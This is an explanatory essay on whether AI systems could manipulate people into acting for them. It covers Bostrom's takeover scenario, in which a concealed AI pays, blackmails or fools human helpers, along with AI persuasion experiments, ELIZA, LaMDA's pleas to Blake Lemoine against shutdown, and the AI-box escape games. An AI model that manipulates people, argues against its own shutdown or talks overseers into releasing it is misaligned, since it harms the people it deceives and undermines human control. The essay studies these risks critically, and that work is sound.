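# Manipulation of people by AI systems to gain their help, and whether it needs general intelligence

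## What is claimed, and how a case can test it

An AI system manipulates a person when it changes what that person believes or does by bypassing their judgement, for instance with false claims, pressure or an attachment the person has formed to it. Researchers on AI risk are especially interested in the possibility that a program, which has no body, could get people to act for it by persuading, charming, deceiving, paying or threatening them. The idea is older than the chatbots that now make it testable. The evidence ranges from a rule-based conversation program of 1966 to experiments and lawsuits of 2026. Much of the disagreement is about how capable a system has to be before people will do things for it.

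### Why a program would need people

A language model, the kind of program behind today's chatbots, produces text. With the right tools it becomes an agent, a model that takes actions over many steps, such as sending messages or spending money. An agent still acts through things that belong to somebody else. A company owns the computers it runs on and can switch them off. A person or a firm holds the bank account, signs the lease, passes the identity check and answers to a court. If a task needs a signature or someone to carry a box, the agent has to find a person, or a robot, which also has an owner.

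The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) gave the classic statement of where this could lead. It lists six tasks at which a machine might excel enough to matter strategically: improving its own intelligence, strategy, social manipulation, hacking, technological research and economic production. Social manipulation covers modelling people's psychology, rhetoric and persuasion. A system good at it could draw on outside resources by recruiting human supporters. If its makers had confined it to an isolated computer (a "boxed" AI), it could talk its gatekeepers into letting it out. It could also persuade states and organisations to adopt a course of action.

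In Bostrom's takeover scenario, an AI improves itself until it far exceeds human ability, then conceals what it can do while it prepares. During this covert phase it needs a way to affect the physical world. It might hack into robots and automated laboratories, make money online and buy services, or persuade human collaborators to serve as its "legs and hands". Bostrom also retells a scenario from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, in which the AI designs proteins and emails the DNA sequences to a laboratory that makes them to order. It then needs one person to mix the vials that arrive by courier, and may pay, blackmail or fool them into doing it. Bostrom writes that finding a gullible internet user and talking them into following simple instructions takes no more skill than people display every day.

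The book contains two very different thresholds. Bostrom thinks that building a machine with any one of the six "superpowers" is probably "AI-complete", meaning as hard as building general intelligence itself. According to *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, an ability counts as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. No experiment with a chatbot comes near to testing that. Getting one stranger to mix some vials is a far lower threshold, and existing cases are relevant to it. Sotala (2018), in *Some conceptual highlights from "Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk"*, worries about an intermediate case, in which an otherwise "dumb" AI has one crucial capability such as social manipulation. Writers disagree on whether such skill would arrive before general intelligence.

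An AI's lack of hands and money also makes it a weaker persuader. The forum post *levels of superpersuasion* discusses persuasive ability beyond that of the most persuasive humans. One of its reasons for doubt is that people often persuade each other by exchanging favours, and intelligence alone does not let a program hand over money, social status or an exciting evening. This seems right, but it applies less to an agent with a budget, and hardly at all to a companion chatbot, which people use mainly for friendship or romance, because the company it provides is itself a favour.

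Government researchers have since taken up a plainer version of Bostrom's point. In *Measuring AI Systems' Ability to Influence Humans*, Gausen (2025) presents her team's work at the UK AI Security Institute and describes influence over people as a critical juncture in many other risks, such as the theft or escape of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) and the loss of human control over AI. For such events to happen, a person may have to do something at some point.

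### Persuasion, manipulation and cooperation

Persuasion is changing what a person believes or does by communicating with them. Manipulation is influence that bypasses the person's judgement. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, a Google DeepMind study, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) make a similar distinction. They say a rational persuader offers facts and reasons and leaves the listener free to reject them, while a manipulator circumvents or degrades the listener's capacity to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting information. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, and coercion as separate because it takes options away. An AI can therefore gain help through a threat or a payment without changing anyone's mind.

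Philosophers have not settled what makes influence manipulative. *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018) surveys theories on which manipulation bypasses reason, is a kind of trickery, or is a kind of pressure. Each has trouble with familiar cases. Nagging is done openly, for example, and a charm offensive may involve no trick. "Getting round a person's judgement" is broad enough to cover all of these. That breadth suits the subject because a chatbot that flatters a lonely user for weeks may never state a falsehood.

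A person can also manipulate someone by saying only true things. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, imagines Anna and Bob discussing the ethics of abortion. Anna is strongly pro-choice and knows facts about fetal development that would make Bob wary of her position. She thinks these facts would mislead him, so she doesn't mention them. Everything she does tell him is true and relevant. Breakey still calls this manipulation, because Anna deliberately withholds evidence from Bob when he has no reason to expect her to. If Bob had known that she was speaking as an advocate, it would be much harder to call this manipulation. Jones and Bergen (2024), in *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics*, also give the selective use of facts as a case where there may be no clear line between rational and manipulative persuasion. A language model does something similar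 to Anna when it gives true facts for only one side to a user who thinks it is neutral.

Anna, though, has beliefs and intentions, and researchers disagree about whether a language model has either. Burtell and Woodside (2023), in *Artificial Influence*, avoid the problem by counting as AI persuasion any process in which an AI system alters its users' beliefs, whether or not anyone intended it. Cooperation needs a similar definition. A person cooperates with an AI when he or she takes an action that serves an aim the system states or pursues, whether or not the system truly has aims. If a chatbot asks its user to post a message on its behalf and the user posts it, the user has cooperated, even if the request only echoes science fiction from the model's training data.

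General intelligence is the ability to do most intellectual tasks, including long-range planning, at about human level or above. A narrow system is competent at one kind of task, such as one game or a fixed style of conversation. A high score on one test does not show whether a machine is general or narrow. Bostrom remarks that an AI with an IQ of 6,455 might have only a bundle of algorithms for answering IQ questions. The same language model can draft contracts, write software and console the bereaved, so when it persuades somebody, it is hard to tell how much of that breadth the persuasion needed.

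### How developers train a language model

Developers first train the program to predict text. They feed it hundreds of billions of words or more, and at each point it assigns a probability to every word (strictly, every fragment of a word) that might come next. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the real text and adjusts the program's weights slightly to make the real continuation more probable. After enough repetitions, the program can continue almost any kind of text, including sales pitches and love letters, so developers don't have to teach it persuasion separately.

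Post-training comes next and shapes how the model behaves towards users. Developers typically train the model to imitate sample conversations. They then have people, or another model, score its replies, and adjust the weights to make the kinds of reply that scored well more likely. This stage largely forms the persona, the character that the model presents in a conversation. If the people who score the replies prefer agreement to correction, the model may become sycophantic, saying what pleases the user even when it is inaccurate or against the user's interests. Finally, whoever deploys the model can place written instructions before each conversation, usually where the user can't see them.

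Jones and Bergen trace persuasive behaviour in a language model to examples in its training text, rewards during later training, and instructions in the conversation. A chatbot's plea for help may come from a novel it learned from, a habit that rewards strengthened, or a fraudster's instructions, and the person reading it has no way to tell which.

### What a persuasion experiment measures

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) uses what is now the usual design. UK adults rated their agreement with a political opinion from 0 to 100, talked with a language model, and then rated it again. The researchers randomly assigned participants either to a model instructed to persuade them or to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so the difference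 between their average ratings afterwards measures the effect of the persuasive conversation.

That gap is the percentage-point effect. If the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is ten points. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o, estimated to be equal in scale but given different post-training, moved opinions by about 8.6 and 11.8 points. These averages don't show whether everyone shifted a little or a few people shifted a lot. That difference matters a lot to an AI that needs only one person's help. The shift also partly fades, with between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remaining one month after a conversation with GPT-4o.

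When the outcome is yes or no, such as signing a petition, an effect of 13 points means 13 more signers per hundred participants than in the control group. Akbulut and colleagues had their control group read information cards that favoured one side, so their effects measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading. A comparison with no persuasion at all would probably give larger effects.

All this is slow and expensive, so developers more often test a model on simulated users. Gausen objects that such tests can detect persuasive arguments in a model's replies but cannot measure their effect, which depends on who the user is, how long the contact lasts and where it happens. In nine studies with 10,101 people, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict whether it succeeded, which supports her objection.

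### Opinions, actions and the AI's own ends

People who discuss AI persuasion often conflate three claims: that an AI system can change opinions, that it can get people to act, and that it can get them to act for the AI's own ends. Evidence for one claim supports the others less than it seems to.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments, with 14,779 UK adults, on whether AI can move people from opinion to action. Some participants talked for about seven minutes with a leading model that had been instructed to get them to sign a real petition, on a topic such as nuclear weapons or the treatment of pigs, without revealing that purpose. The control group talked with a model about a neutral topic such as recycling. Participants counted as signers only if they went to a separate website, entered a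 name and email address, agreed to receive updates and pressed the button. The persuasive conversation raised the signing rate by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.7 in the second.

So people did act, but the conditions that changed opinions most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. Across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support for the petition and the effect on signing was 0.05. Across the eight persuasion strategies in the second, it was 0.18. Neither is distinguishable from zero. Supplying facts about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but produced the fewest signatures (16.2 points). Letting the model choose freely among all the strategies produced the most (23.7 points). Eight or 15 data points are too few to rule out a moderate link, and the strategies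 differed so little in signatures that a link would have been hard to see.

In an exploratory analysis, opinions changed mostly among people who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who did. This suggests that the models mostly got sympathisers to do something they already approved of, which is a real power but different from converting people. Signing also took little effort, and the researchers had paid participants for their attention. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) extends the result to gifts from participants' own bonus money, again in a paid study.

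None of this is evidence about the AI's own goals. The researchers chose the petitions and wrote the instructions, and campaigning organisations got the signatures. Jones and Bergen distinguish misuse, in which someone deliberately uses an AI tool to cause harm, from misalignment, in which the system has learned to behave harmfully without its user intending it. Using a chatbot to defraud a pensioner is misuse, however persuasive the chatbot is. To show that an AI recruits people for itself, a case would need to include a request that no user or operator asked for, and some sign that the system pursues the same aim across different conversations. A single line that happened to fit a user's story would not be enough.

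### Four questions for every case

The cases are so different (a parlour experiment, a board game, a wrongful-death suit) that comparing them requires asking the same questions about each.

- What did people do? Moving a slider on a survey, signing a petition, handing over money and breaking the law are all "influence", and they differ enormously in what they cost the person.
- Whose aim did it serve? It may have been the experimenter's, the company's, a criminal's, the user's own, or one that the system stated or pursued without anyone's instruction.
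- What abilities did the system need? A success by a very capable model does not show that the task required one. Successes by simple programs are more informative here, and so are experiments that vary a model's size or training while holding the task fixed.
- How many people did it move, and of what kind? Paid volunteers, expert game players and people in a mental health crisis are not interchangeable. In Yudkowsky's scenario a single recruit is enough, so a rare effect can matter. But an account of one person who obeyed a chatbot gives no rate until somebody also counts the users who had similar conversations and did nothing.

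## ELIZA and LaMDA: people who credited a chatbot with a mind

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations with people. It had no goals, didn't learn and remembered almost nothing, yet some users thought it was a person. Its whole mechanism can be described in a few pages, so it shows that people can treat even a very simple program as though it understands them.

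### How ELIZA produced a reply

In *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) set out to dispel the impression that the program had a mind by explaining how it worked. He wrote that once someone explains a program's workings plainly enough, "its magic crumbles away".

ELIZA works from a script, which is a list of keywords with rules attached to each. A decomposition rule is a template that splits a sentence into parts if the sentence fits it. A reassembly rule builds a reply out of those parts. The best-known script, DOCTOR, imitates a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly turns the patient's own statements back as questions. Weizenbaum traces what happens when the user types "You are very helpful":

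1. ELIZA scans the sentence from left to right and finds the keyword "you". It swaps "you" for "I", which leaves "I are very helpful".
2. It tries the first decomposition rule for that keyword, `(0 I REMIND YOU OF 0)`, in which each 0 stands for any number of words, including none. The sentence doesn't fit.
3. It tries the next rule, `(0 I ARE 0)`. This one fits, and splits the sentence into four parts: nothing, "I", "are" and "very helpful".
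4. The first reassembly rule under that template is `(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I AM 4)`. ELIZA puts the fourth part in place of the 4 and types "What makes you think I am very helpful".

The next sentence that fits the same template gets the second reassembly rule, which begins "Does it please you to believe I am". In the conversation that made the program famous, a young woman types that ELIZA is afraid of her, and ELIZA replies "Does it please you to believe I am afraid of you". ELIZA produced this reply, which reads like a shrewd therapist's deflection, only because the template had already matched once, a few lines earlier.

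ELIZA ranks some keywords above others. In "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranks "I", because Weizenbaum thought that people who talk about everybody usually have somebody particular in mind. ELIZA therefore types a question about who that is. The psychological insight in that rule is Weizenbaum's. If a sentence contains no keyword, ELIZA types something like "Please go on" or brings back a phrase it stored earlier. At the end of the famous conversation, the woman types only "Bullies", and ELIZA types a question about whether that has anything to do with her boyfriend having made her come there, which she had mentioned near the start. The largest dictionary Weizenbaum had tried contained about 50 keywords.

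Much of the rest of the illusion came from casting ELIZA as a therapist. If a psychiatrist hears about a boat trip and answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that he has a reason for asking, not that he has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum thought that users supplied the knowledge and insight they saw in ELIZA, and that they would defend this impression, up to a point, by finding clever interpretations for odd replies. Such illusions interested him before he wrote ELIZA. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) points to a 1962 article in which he admired a simple board-game program for its "wonderful illusion of spontaneity". It argues that he meant ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret and misinterpret each other, and did not intend to invent the chatbot. DOCTOR was also one of several scripts. Berry, Ciston and colleagues found others in the MIT archives, including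 one for teaching mathematics (*Inventing ELIZA*, 2025).

### What ELIZA's users did

In the one sentence of his 1966 paper about users who were fooled, Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human. He gave no numbers and did not describe what he had told these people beforehand.

The best-known story about the program appeared a year later, in Weizenbaum's *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967). He wrote that his secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and knew it was a machine. One day she asked to try it, and after typing a few sentences she turned to him and said, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He offered this as a sign of how well the program kept up the illusion of understanding, but in his 1976 book *Computer Power and Human Reason* he retold it as a warning. He wrote in the book that people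 quickly became deeply emotionally involved with the program, and that brief exposure to it could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". According to The New Republic's *Does It Hold Up?*, he kept telling the story for the rest of his life.

The Eliza Archaeology project's *Weizenbaum's Secretary* (2024) describes a search of MIT's records that has not yet found the secretary's name. Later writers often confuse her with the young woman in the published conversation, who may be someone else or a composite of several users. Weizenbaum also edited that conversation. In a version from March 1965, the woman hopes to get along with her father, but in the published version it is her mother. There is better evidence for the program's side of the conversation. *ELIZA Reanimated* describes how a team restored the original program from a printout and got it to reproduce the published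 conversation almost exactly, although the recovered code lacks a few features that Weizenbaum described in 1966.

I see no good reason to doubt that the secretary asked for privacy, since Weizenbaum reported it soon after the event.

 

What she meant by it is less clear. Someone typing about her private life may not want her boss to read it, and people keep diaries private without thinking that the diary understands them. Weizenbaum also told first-time users to imagine a problem, pretend they were talking with a psychiatrist and always stay in that role. People who followed those instructions well would have looked much like people who believed the machine understood them.

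Writers now call the tendency to see understanding in a program's words the ELIZA effect. Evidence from the 1960s supports its existence in at least some users, but they gave the program only their attention and their confidences. No account describes anyone doing ELIZA a favour, and the DOCTOR script only prompts users to keep talking.

### LaMDA and Blake Lemoine

LaMDA was a language model that Google had built for conversation. According to Michigan Public's *The Google engineer who sees company's AI as 'sentient'* (2022), the engineer Blake Lemoine's job was to find out whether it showed prejudice, for instance against particular religions. He came to believe that it was sentient, meaning that it had feelings and experiences of its own. He made the case to his colleagues in *Is LaMDA Sentient?* (Lemoine, 2022), an interview that he and a collaborator had conducted with LaMDA in March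 2022.

LaMDA's replies in the interview describe a "very deep fear" of being turned off, which "would be exactly like death for me". Others express a wish to be accepted as a person and a worry about being used as a tool. When Lemoine wrote that his colleagues were good people who did not yet understand, and that "we can teach them together", the reply was a request for him to promise. He promised to do everything he could to make sure others treated LaMDA well.

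He acted on that promise by taking his concerns to Google, giving the transcripts to *The Washington Post* and publishing the interview in June 2022. He also found LaMDA a lawyer. TechRadar's *Google's AI hires a lawyer, but it's me who needs a counselor* retells a version in which LaMDA asked for one and Lemoine invited an attorney to his home to talk with it. Lemoine told *Wired*, in remarks that Fortune (2022) reprinted, that "LaMDA chose to retain his services" and that he himself was "just the catalyst". He said that the lawyer began making filings on LaMDA's behalf and that Google responded with a cease-and-desist letter, which Google denied sending. The arrangement seems to have collapsed within weeks. Lemoine told Futurism, in *Better Call HAL*, that the lawyer had backed off because he feared losing his licence.

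Almost everything about the lawyer comes from Lemoine, who did not identify him when Futurism asked. The published interview contains no request for legal help. The consequences for Lemoine himself are much better established. Google rejected his view of LaMDA and put him on paid leave, as ZDNet's *Sentient?* reported, and fired him that summer, according to Fortune (2023). In a later interview with Futurism, he still held that some AI agents are sentient.

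### Why the pleas are weak evidence of an aim

LaMDA could do far more than ELIZA. In the interview it discusses *Les Misérables*, interprets a Zen koan and makes up a fable about a wise owl. *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a 2022 news summary, explains that LaMDA sent the highest-rated of its possible responses and could look up facts using an external search system. Nothing in Lemoine's account suggests that it could email or pay a lawyer. It produced text when somebody wrote to it, and Lemoine took the actions outside the conversation.

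Much of LaMDA's output about itself was false. One reply gives time with "friends and family" as a source of joy. Another mentions going for days without talking to anyone and starting to feel lonely, although a language model does no computing between messages. When Lemoine asked why LaMDA told stories about things it had never done, such as being in a classroom, it replied that it was trying to empathise. A simpler explanation is that people wrote the training text, and people who write about joy and loneliness mention their families and days spent alone. The stated fear of being turned off may likewise come from science fiction in that text.

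The interviewers' questions also invited LaMDA to play a character of this kind. LaMDA opens by introducing itself as a friendly and helpful "language model for dialog applications". A few messages later, Lemoine writes that he is assuming it would like more people at Google to know that it is sentient, and asks whether that is true. LaMDA answers "Absolutely" and says that it is a person. A system trained to continue a conversation fittingly will often go along with a premise like that.

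The collaborator told LaMDA about Johnny 5, the robot in the film *Short Circuit*, who struggles to convince people that he is sentient and finds some friends who recognise it. LaMDA replied, "I need more of Johnny 5's friends", and asked whether they could find someone like that. Out of context, the reply looks like an AI recruiting human allies, but the request follows from the plot that the collaborator had just described.

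LaMDA may still have had aims, but its sentences do little to show whether it did, because a system with no wish to survive would also produce them, given these prompts. A better test would open many conversations neutrally, or with the opposite assumption, and count how often LaMDA made the same plea. Lemoine's document reports no such test. He did ask LaMDA whether he might be projecting, which was a fair challenge, but by then LaMDA was already in the role of a person arguing for recognition.

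Lemoine's best counter-argument is that LaMDA kept saying it wanted to be known and respected as a person, sometimes without a prompt. That would matter if it held across independent conversations, but the interview can't establish this, because he and his collaborator assembled it from nine sessions, reordered some exchanges and edited some of their own prompts for readability. They say they left LaMDA's wording alone, apart from joining some replies, and they gave colleagues links to the full transcripts. Lemoine also reports that LaMDA's personas varied between conversations, though some traits seemed stable. The linguist Emily Bender, quoted by ZDNet, thought he was projecting human qualities onto a machine that can "mindlessly generate words".

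### Belief and help without a plan

ELIZA shows that even a very simple program can bring about the first step, in which a person responds to it as if it understood. ELIZA could not have planned anything, because it discarded nearly everything the user typed. Weizenbaum pointed out that every reply in his famous conversation except the last responds only to the sentence just before it, and that readers supply the continuity themselves.

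Lemoine gave up far more to help LaMDA than a few confidences, but LaMDA is a large language model, so his case doesn't show that a program as simple as ELIZA could have obtained such help. It does weaken the idea that obtaining it requires long-range planning. Each of LaMDA's pleas makes sense as a response to what Lemoine or his collaborator had just written, and nothing in the story requires the model to have planned where the conversation should lead.

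Lemoine's actions served an aim that LaMDA stated, so they count as cooperation, but there is no sign that LaMDA chose him. Google assigned him to test it. Other researchers in the same group also tested chatbots built on LaMDA, but nobody has published a count of how they reacted. A chatbot that talks to enough people may reach someone who is ready to act for it, even if it cannot identify such people. This possibility is also relevant to the users who later campaigned for OpenAI's GPT-4o.

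It is just as unclear where the goal came from. Lemoine opened the March interview already assuming that LaMDA was sentient and wanted recognition, so the interview can't show how he came to think so. If LaMDA persuaded him of anything, it did so in earlier conversations. Bostrom's boxed AI would have a harder task, because it would have to find out what would influence a gatekeeper who intends to keep it confined, and then get him to do something he had meant to refuse.

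## The AI-box experiments: talking a person into releasing an AI

In 2002, Eliezer Yudkowsky began testing whether an AI could persuade a gatekeeper to release it, even if the gatekeeper intended to keep it confined. No AI of the time could play the part, so he played it himself. He and the person playing the gatekeeper typed messages to each other, and he won if the gatekeeper agreed to let the AI out.

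### The dispute behind the games

*AI-Box Experiments* (Yudkowsky, 2002), a mailing-list message, presents the disagreement as a dialogue. The first speaker wants to build an AI on sealed hardware, with a single channel to its programmers, and release it only when they are convinced that it is safe. The second replies that this might hold a machine less intelligent than a human, but that a "transhuman" AI, one well beyond human intelligence, would make its keepers want to release it. The second speaker thinks such an AI could probably take over a human mind through text alone. The first can't imagine any words that would do this to him, and says he can always refuse. (The economist Bryan Caplan also doubts that words could have such power.) The second then offers to play the AI for at least two hours and to pay him ten dollars if he holds out.

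A game between two humans can't directly show what a superhuman mind could do, but Yudkowsky argues that if a person can talk his way out, a much more capable machine should be able to as well. When a reader asked what the games would prove, he gave a narrower purpose in *Re: AI-Box Experiments* (2002). He wanted to refute people who said that even a transhuman AI couldn't persuade them against their will, because they couldn't imagine what it would say. He later wrote in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008) that someone who can't think of a convincing argument has merely failed to find one so far.

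### The rules

The first two games had only two rules, a minimum of two hours and secrecy about what the players said. Yudkowsky then wrote a fuller protocol, which most later players adopted or adapted:

- The players communicate only by text, and the gatekeeper must keep talking with the AI player for the full two hours. They may go on longer if the gatekeeper is willing.
- The AI player may lie, and may threaten or promise anything within the story, but may not offer real money or make real threats.
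- The gatekeeper must release the AI knowingly and voluntarily. A release obtained by a trick of wording doesn't count.
- The gatekeeper may resist by any means, including bad arguments and dropping out of character.
- Neither player reveals anything except the result, unless both consent.

The AI player also has some control over the story. If the gatekeeper demands a cure for cancer, for instance, the AI player can declare that the AI has supplied one. But the rules strongly favour the gatekeeper, who can win by typing "no" for two hours. Tuxedage, a pseudonymous player who took up the game in 2013, disliked this and wrote stricter rules that required gatekeepers to read and consider the AI player's messages.

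One reader objected that the AI player could cheat, starting with a false promise to follow the rules. Yudkowsky answered that the AI player wins only when the gatekeeper announces that he let the AI out. This protects the gatekeeper from a false claim of victory, but the two players could still agree to mislead the public about the result.

### Twelve games

Yudkowsky played the AI five times and won three. In the first two games, each gatekeeper would have received a small sum for keeping him in the box, but both let him out, the second after about four hours. People then began offering him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them. Yudkowsky writes that these challengers seemed merely curious, not sincerely convinced that a transhuman AI would fail, but that the money tempted him. He checked that they could afford to lose it, then played three more games, winning the first and losing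 the other two. He stopped playing because he disliked the person he turned into when he started to lose.

Tuxedage lost a first game as the AI in January 2013. Tuxedage's *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)* (2013) reports two wins in September, one as gatekeeper and one as the AI. Tuxedage's *AI Box Experiment Update #3* (2013) reports two more losses as the AI. The update gives a record of three wins and three losses, but this includes the game as gatekeeper and another win that the update doesn't describe. Tuxedage won one of the four documented games as the AI.

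Participants have published detailed accounts of two later wins by the AI player. pinkgothic (2015), in *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)*, describes beating a gatekeeper who had put the chance of losing at 0%. In *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* (2024), datawitch describes losing to a housemate, Ra, after about four hours.

| Date | AI player | Gatekeeper | Money at stake | Result |
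|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2002 | Yudkowsky | Nathan Russell | $10 | Released |
| July 2002 | Yudkowsky | David McFadzean | $20 | Released |
| By 2008 (three games) | Yudkowsky | Three paying challengers | Thousands of dollars | One released, two held |
| January 2013 | Tuxedage | Another player | Unknown | Held |
| September 2013 | Fjoelsvider | Tuxedage | Unknown | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | SoundLogic | Unknown | Released |
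| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Alexei | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Held |
| September 2013 | Tuxedage | Anonymous | $300 to play, $750 if the AI won | Held |
| 2015 | pinkgothic | Tarwedge | None | Released |
| 2024 | Ra | datawitch | None | Released |

The gatekeeper released the AI in six of these twelve games. The AI player's true win rate is probably well below half, because people are much more likely to write up a gatekeeper's surprising defeat than an uneventful win. Under datawitch's post, one commenter who had "predictably" won as gatekeeper wondered how many other gatekeepers had won without reporting it, and another recalled an easy win from about 2015. Tuxedage also called wins by the AI player the exception among the many games people had played.

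### Who the players were

Yudkowsky described his results as "strictly anecdotal evidence" and required further opponents to advocate boxing as a real safety measure and to say that they couldn't imagine a transhuman AI persuading them. The condition suited his purpose of refuting such people, but his paying challengers didn't fit it well. Tuxedage picked the highest bidders for the last two games. Nobody chose gatekeepers at random, and most of those after 2002 came from the circle around LessWrong, a forum that Yudkowsky founded and whose members often discuss AI risk.

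*What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment* (2023) argues that people who have thought a lot about strange AI scenarios, and who are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument, make bad guards. It suggests choosing people with simple, firm moral convictions instead, or people trained to resist persuasion, such as spies or prison guards. It also points out that prisoners rarely talk guards into freeing them, which would be surprising if a clever person could talk his way out of a box about half the time. It suggests that even Yudkowsky would be very unlikely to persuade a prison guard to free him within a few hours.

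Commenters replied that a guard who frees a prisoner will almost certainly be punished, while the prisoner has little to offer and must spend the rest of his life in hiding. A powerful AI could promise or threaten far more. Another commenter pointed out that somebody who released a dangerous AI might be arrested too. In the game, though, the AI player can often write that risk out of the story. The prison comparison seems to me a good reason to doubt that ordinary people can often persuade a trained guard to release them, but it is weaker evidence about a superhuman AI.

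A well-run laboratory could also require several people to approve a release. None of the twelve games tested that.

### Secrecy

After the first two games, Yudkowsky refused to publish the conversations because readers would say they wouldn't have fallen for that particular argument. He added that he didn't want anyone else to know "the human root password" (a root password gives full control of a computer). Six years later he wrote that he had used no clever trick and had "just" done it "the hard way".

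His worry about readers was justified. When pinkgothic and the gatekeeper published most of their conversation by mutual consent, one commenter wrote, "I would never do what the Gatekeeper did here", at least if they were worried that the AI might be unfriendly. But the commenter found the conversation convincing evidence that *somebody* would release a boxed AI. Another reader accepted that the game was real but still couldn't believe the result. These readers could argue about the details of a published conversation, which they can't do with the secret games.

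Secrecy can also hide flaws in the experiment. A commenter on datawitch's post said a reported release might mislead if, for example, the AI player had bribed the gatekeeper or the gatekeeper wanted people to take AI risk more seriously. He proposed that a trusted third party read the conversation and report only whether such things had happened. datawitch's reason for keeping the conversation secret was that it contained private matters and would have gone differently if the players had expected to publish it.

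Outsiders checked some of the games. A reader of the conversation between Tuxedage and SoundLogic confirmed that they followed the rules, and Alexei did the same for Tuxedage's game with the anonymous gatekeeper. These checks make it unlikely that the two games were made up, but they can't show why a gatekeeper gave in. In 2002, the programmer Hal Finney had suggested another safeguard, in which third parties would question the gatekeeper in public before the game and give him reasons to refuse, so that everyone could see how firm he was. Yudkowsky said he would suggest it next time.

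### Playing a gatekeeper and being one

Every gatekeeper knew that the other player was human and that typing the release would endanger nobody. A gatekeeper absorbed in the story may release the AI because their character would, or because it makes a better ending. This makes it hard to infer what a real guard would do.

A forum user quoted by Yudkowsky was astonished that anyone would agree to release the AI when there was no real AI and they could gain ten dollars by refusing. Knowing that the opponent is human can help either side. The gatekeeper has no machine to fear or feel sorry for, but may care about the person playing it. One gatekeeper, datawitch, lived with Ra, who played the AI and knew datawitch well. datawitch argues in a post that an AI with access to a person's private messages would also know that person well.

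datawitch also argues that the low stakes have to be set against the AI player's handicaps. A real guard would have to hold out day after day, against something far more capable than a housemate, and a real AI could escape by a route that needed nobody's consent. These are good reasons to expect a real superintelligence to do better than Ra. They don't show that Ra would have won if datawitch had believed that a release would cost lives.

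The games with larger sums come a little closer to testing this. In the five games in which the gatekeeper is known to have risked hundreds or thousands of dollars, the AI player won once. The gatekeeper who lost later wrote that he had tried to be indifferent to the money and had wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky couldn't beat anyone with a strong outside motive to win. Five games is a small sample, and Alexei had also negotiated a rule that let him, not the AI player, decide facts about the imagined world. Still, the results fit the suspicion that gatekeepers give in more readily when it costs them little.

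Some gatekeepers are still confident enough to bet that they would win. A commenter on datawitch's post offered to risk $10,000 against an AI player's $1,000. At those odds, an AI player with even a one-in-ten chance of winning would come out ahead on average.

Alexei and the anonymous gatekeeper were confident too, and they held out, but both said afterwards that they had come close to losing. Before the games, Alexei had given Tuxedage a 2% chance of winning and the anonymous gatekeeper had given less than 1%, while Tuxedage had predicted 90% and 85%. Their reports suggest that a determined refusal takes more effort than people expect. However, each had paid $300 to play, and Tuxedage wondered whether that was partly why they were impressed.

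SoundLogic released the AI but no longer stood by the decision after thinking it over, and by then a real AI would already have been free.

### How much skill a win takes

If the reports are honest, someone with human-level skill can win against some gatekeepers, and that skill may not need to be exceptional. pinkgothic, who played for fun and expected to lose, won and claims no talent for persuasive argument. Current models may well be persuasive enough to win too, since *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* found that they outperformed human experts on other persuasion tasks.

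The games give no evidence about systems below human level. A person played the AI every time, so a win doesn't show how much of that person's general intelligence and lifetime's experience of other people was necessary. A better test would have language models of varying ability play the AI against human gatekeepers with something to lose, but nobody appears to have published one.

In the closest published experiment, language models play both roles. Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, instructed one copy of a model to play a prisoner and another to play a guard. The guard's goal was to keep order, and the prisoner's was either to get an extra hour in the yard or to escape. The guard sent ten messages and the prisoner nine, and human readers then judged whether the prisoner had succeeded. The researchers tried five openly available models and dropped two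 that kept confusing the roles.

With the remaining three models, the prisoner obtained yard time in 23% to 65% of valid conversations, depending on the model, but escaped in only 3.4% to 6.5%. In many of the escape games (91% with one model), the prisoner never tried to persuade the guard, so the low escape figures don't measure how often a guard refused when asked. The guard's assigned personality also affected the result. These were fairly weak models by present standards, and a model's agreeing to release a prisoner from an imaginary prison is little evidence that a person would.

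## Cicero: a narrow system that won allies in the game Diplomacy

In August 2022, researchers at Meta, the company that owns Facebook, entered a program called Cicero in an online league for the board game Diplomacy. Cicero negotiated by text with people who didn't know that one of the players was a program, whereas in the AI-box games a person had played the machine. Because Cicero could only play Diplomacy, it is the clearest case of a narrow system that got people to cooperate with it.

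Diplomacy has seven players, each commanding the armies and fleets of a European power. The map has 34 supply centres, and a player who controls 18 of them wins outright. In each turn, the players exchange private messages in pairs and then all submit their orders at the same time. Two equally strong units block each other, but a unit can add its strength to another, including another player's, so players seldom get far without an ally. Agreements are not binding, so a player can promise support and then attack.

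### From the board to a message

Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues (2022), in *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy*, describe a system whose two main parts are a planner that chooses moves and a language model that writes messages about them. The language model was fairly small, with 2.7 billion weights. The team trained it on text from the internet and then on the messages from 40,408 games between people.

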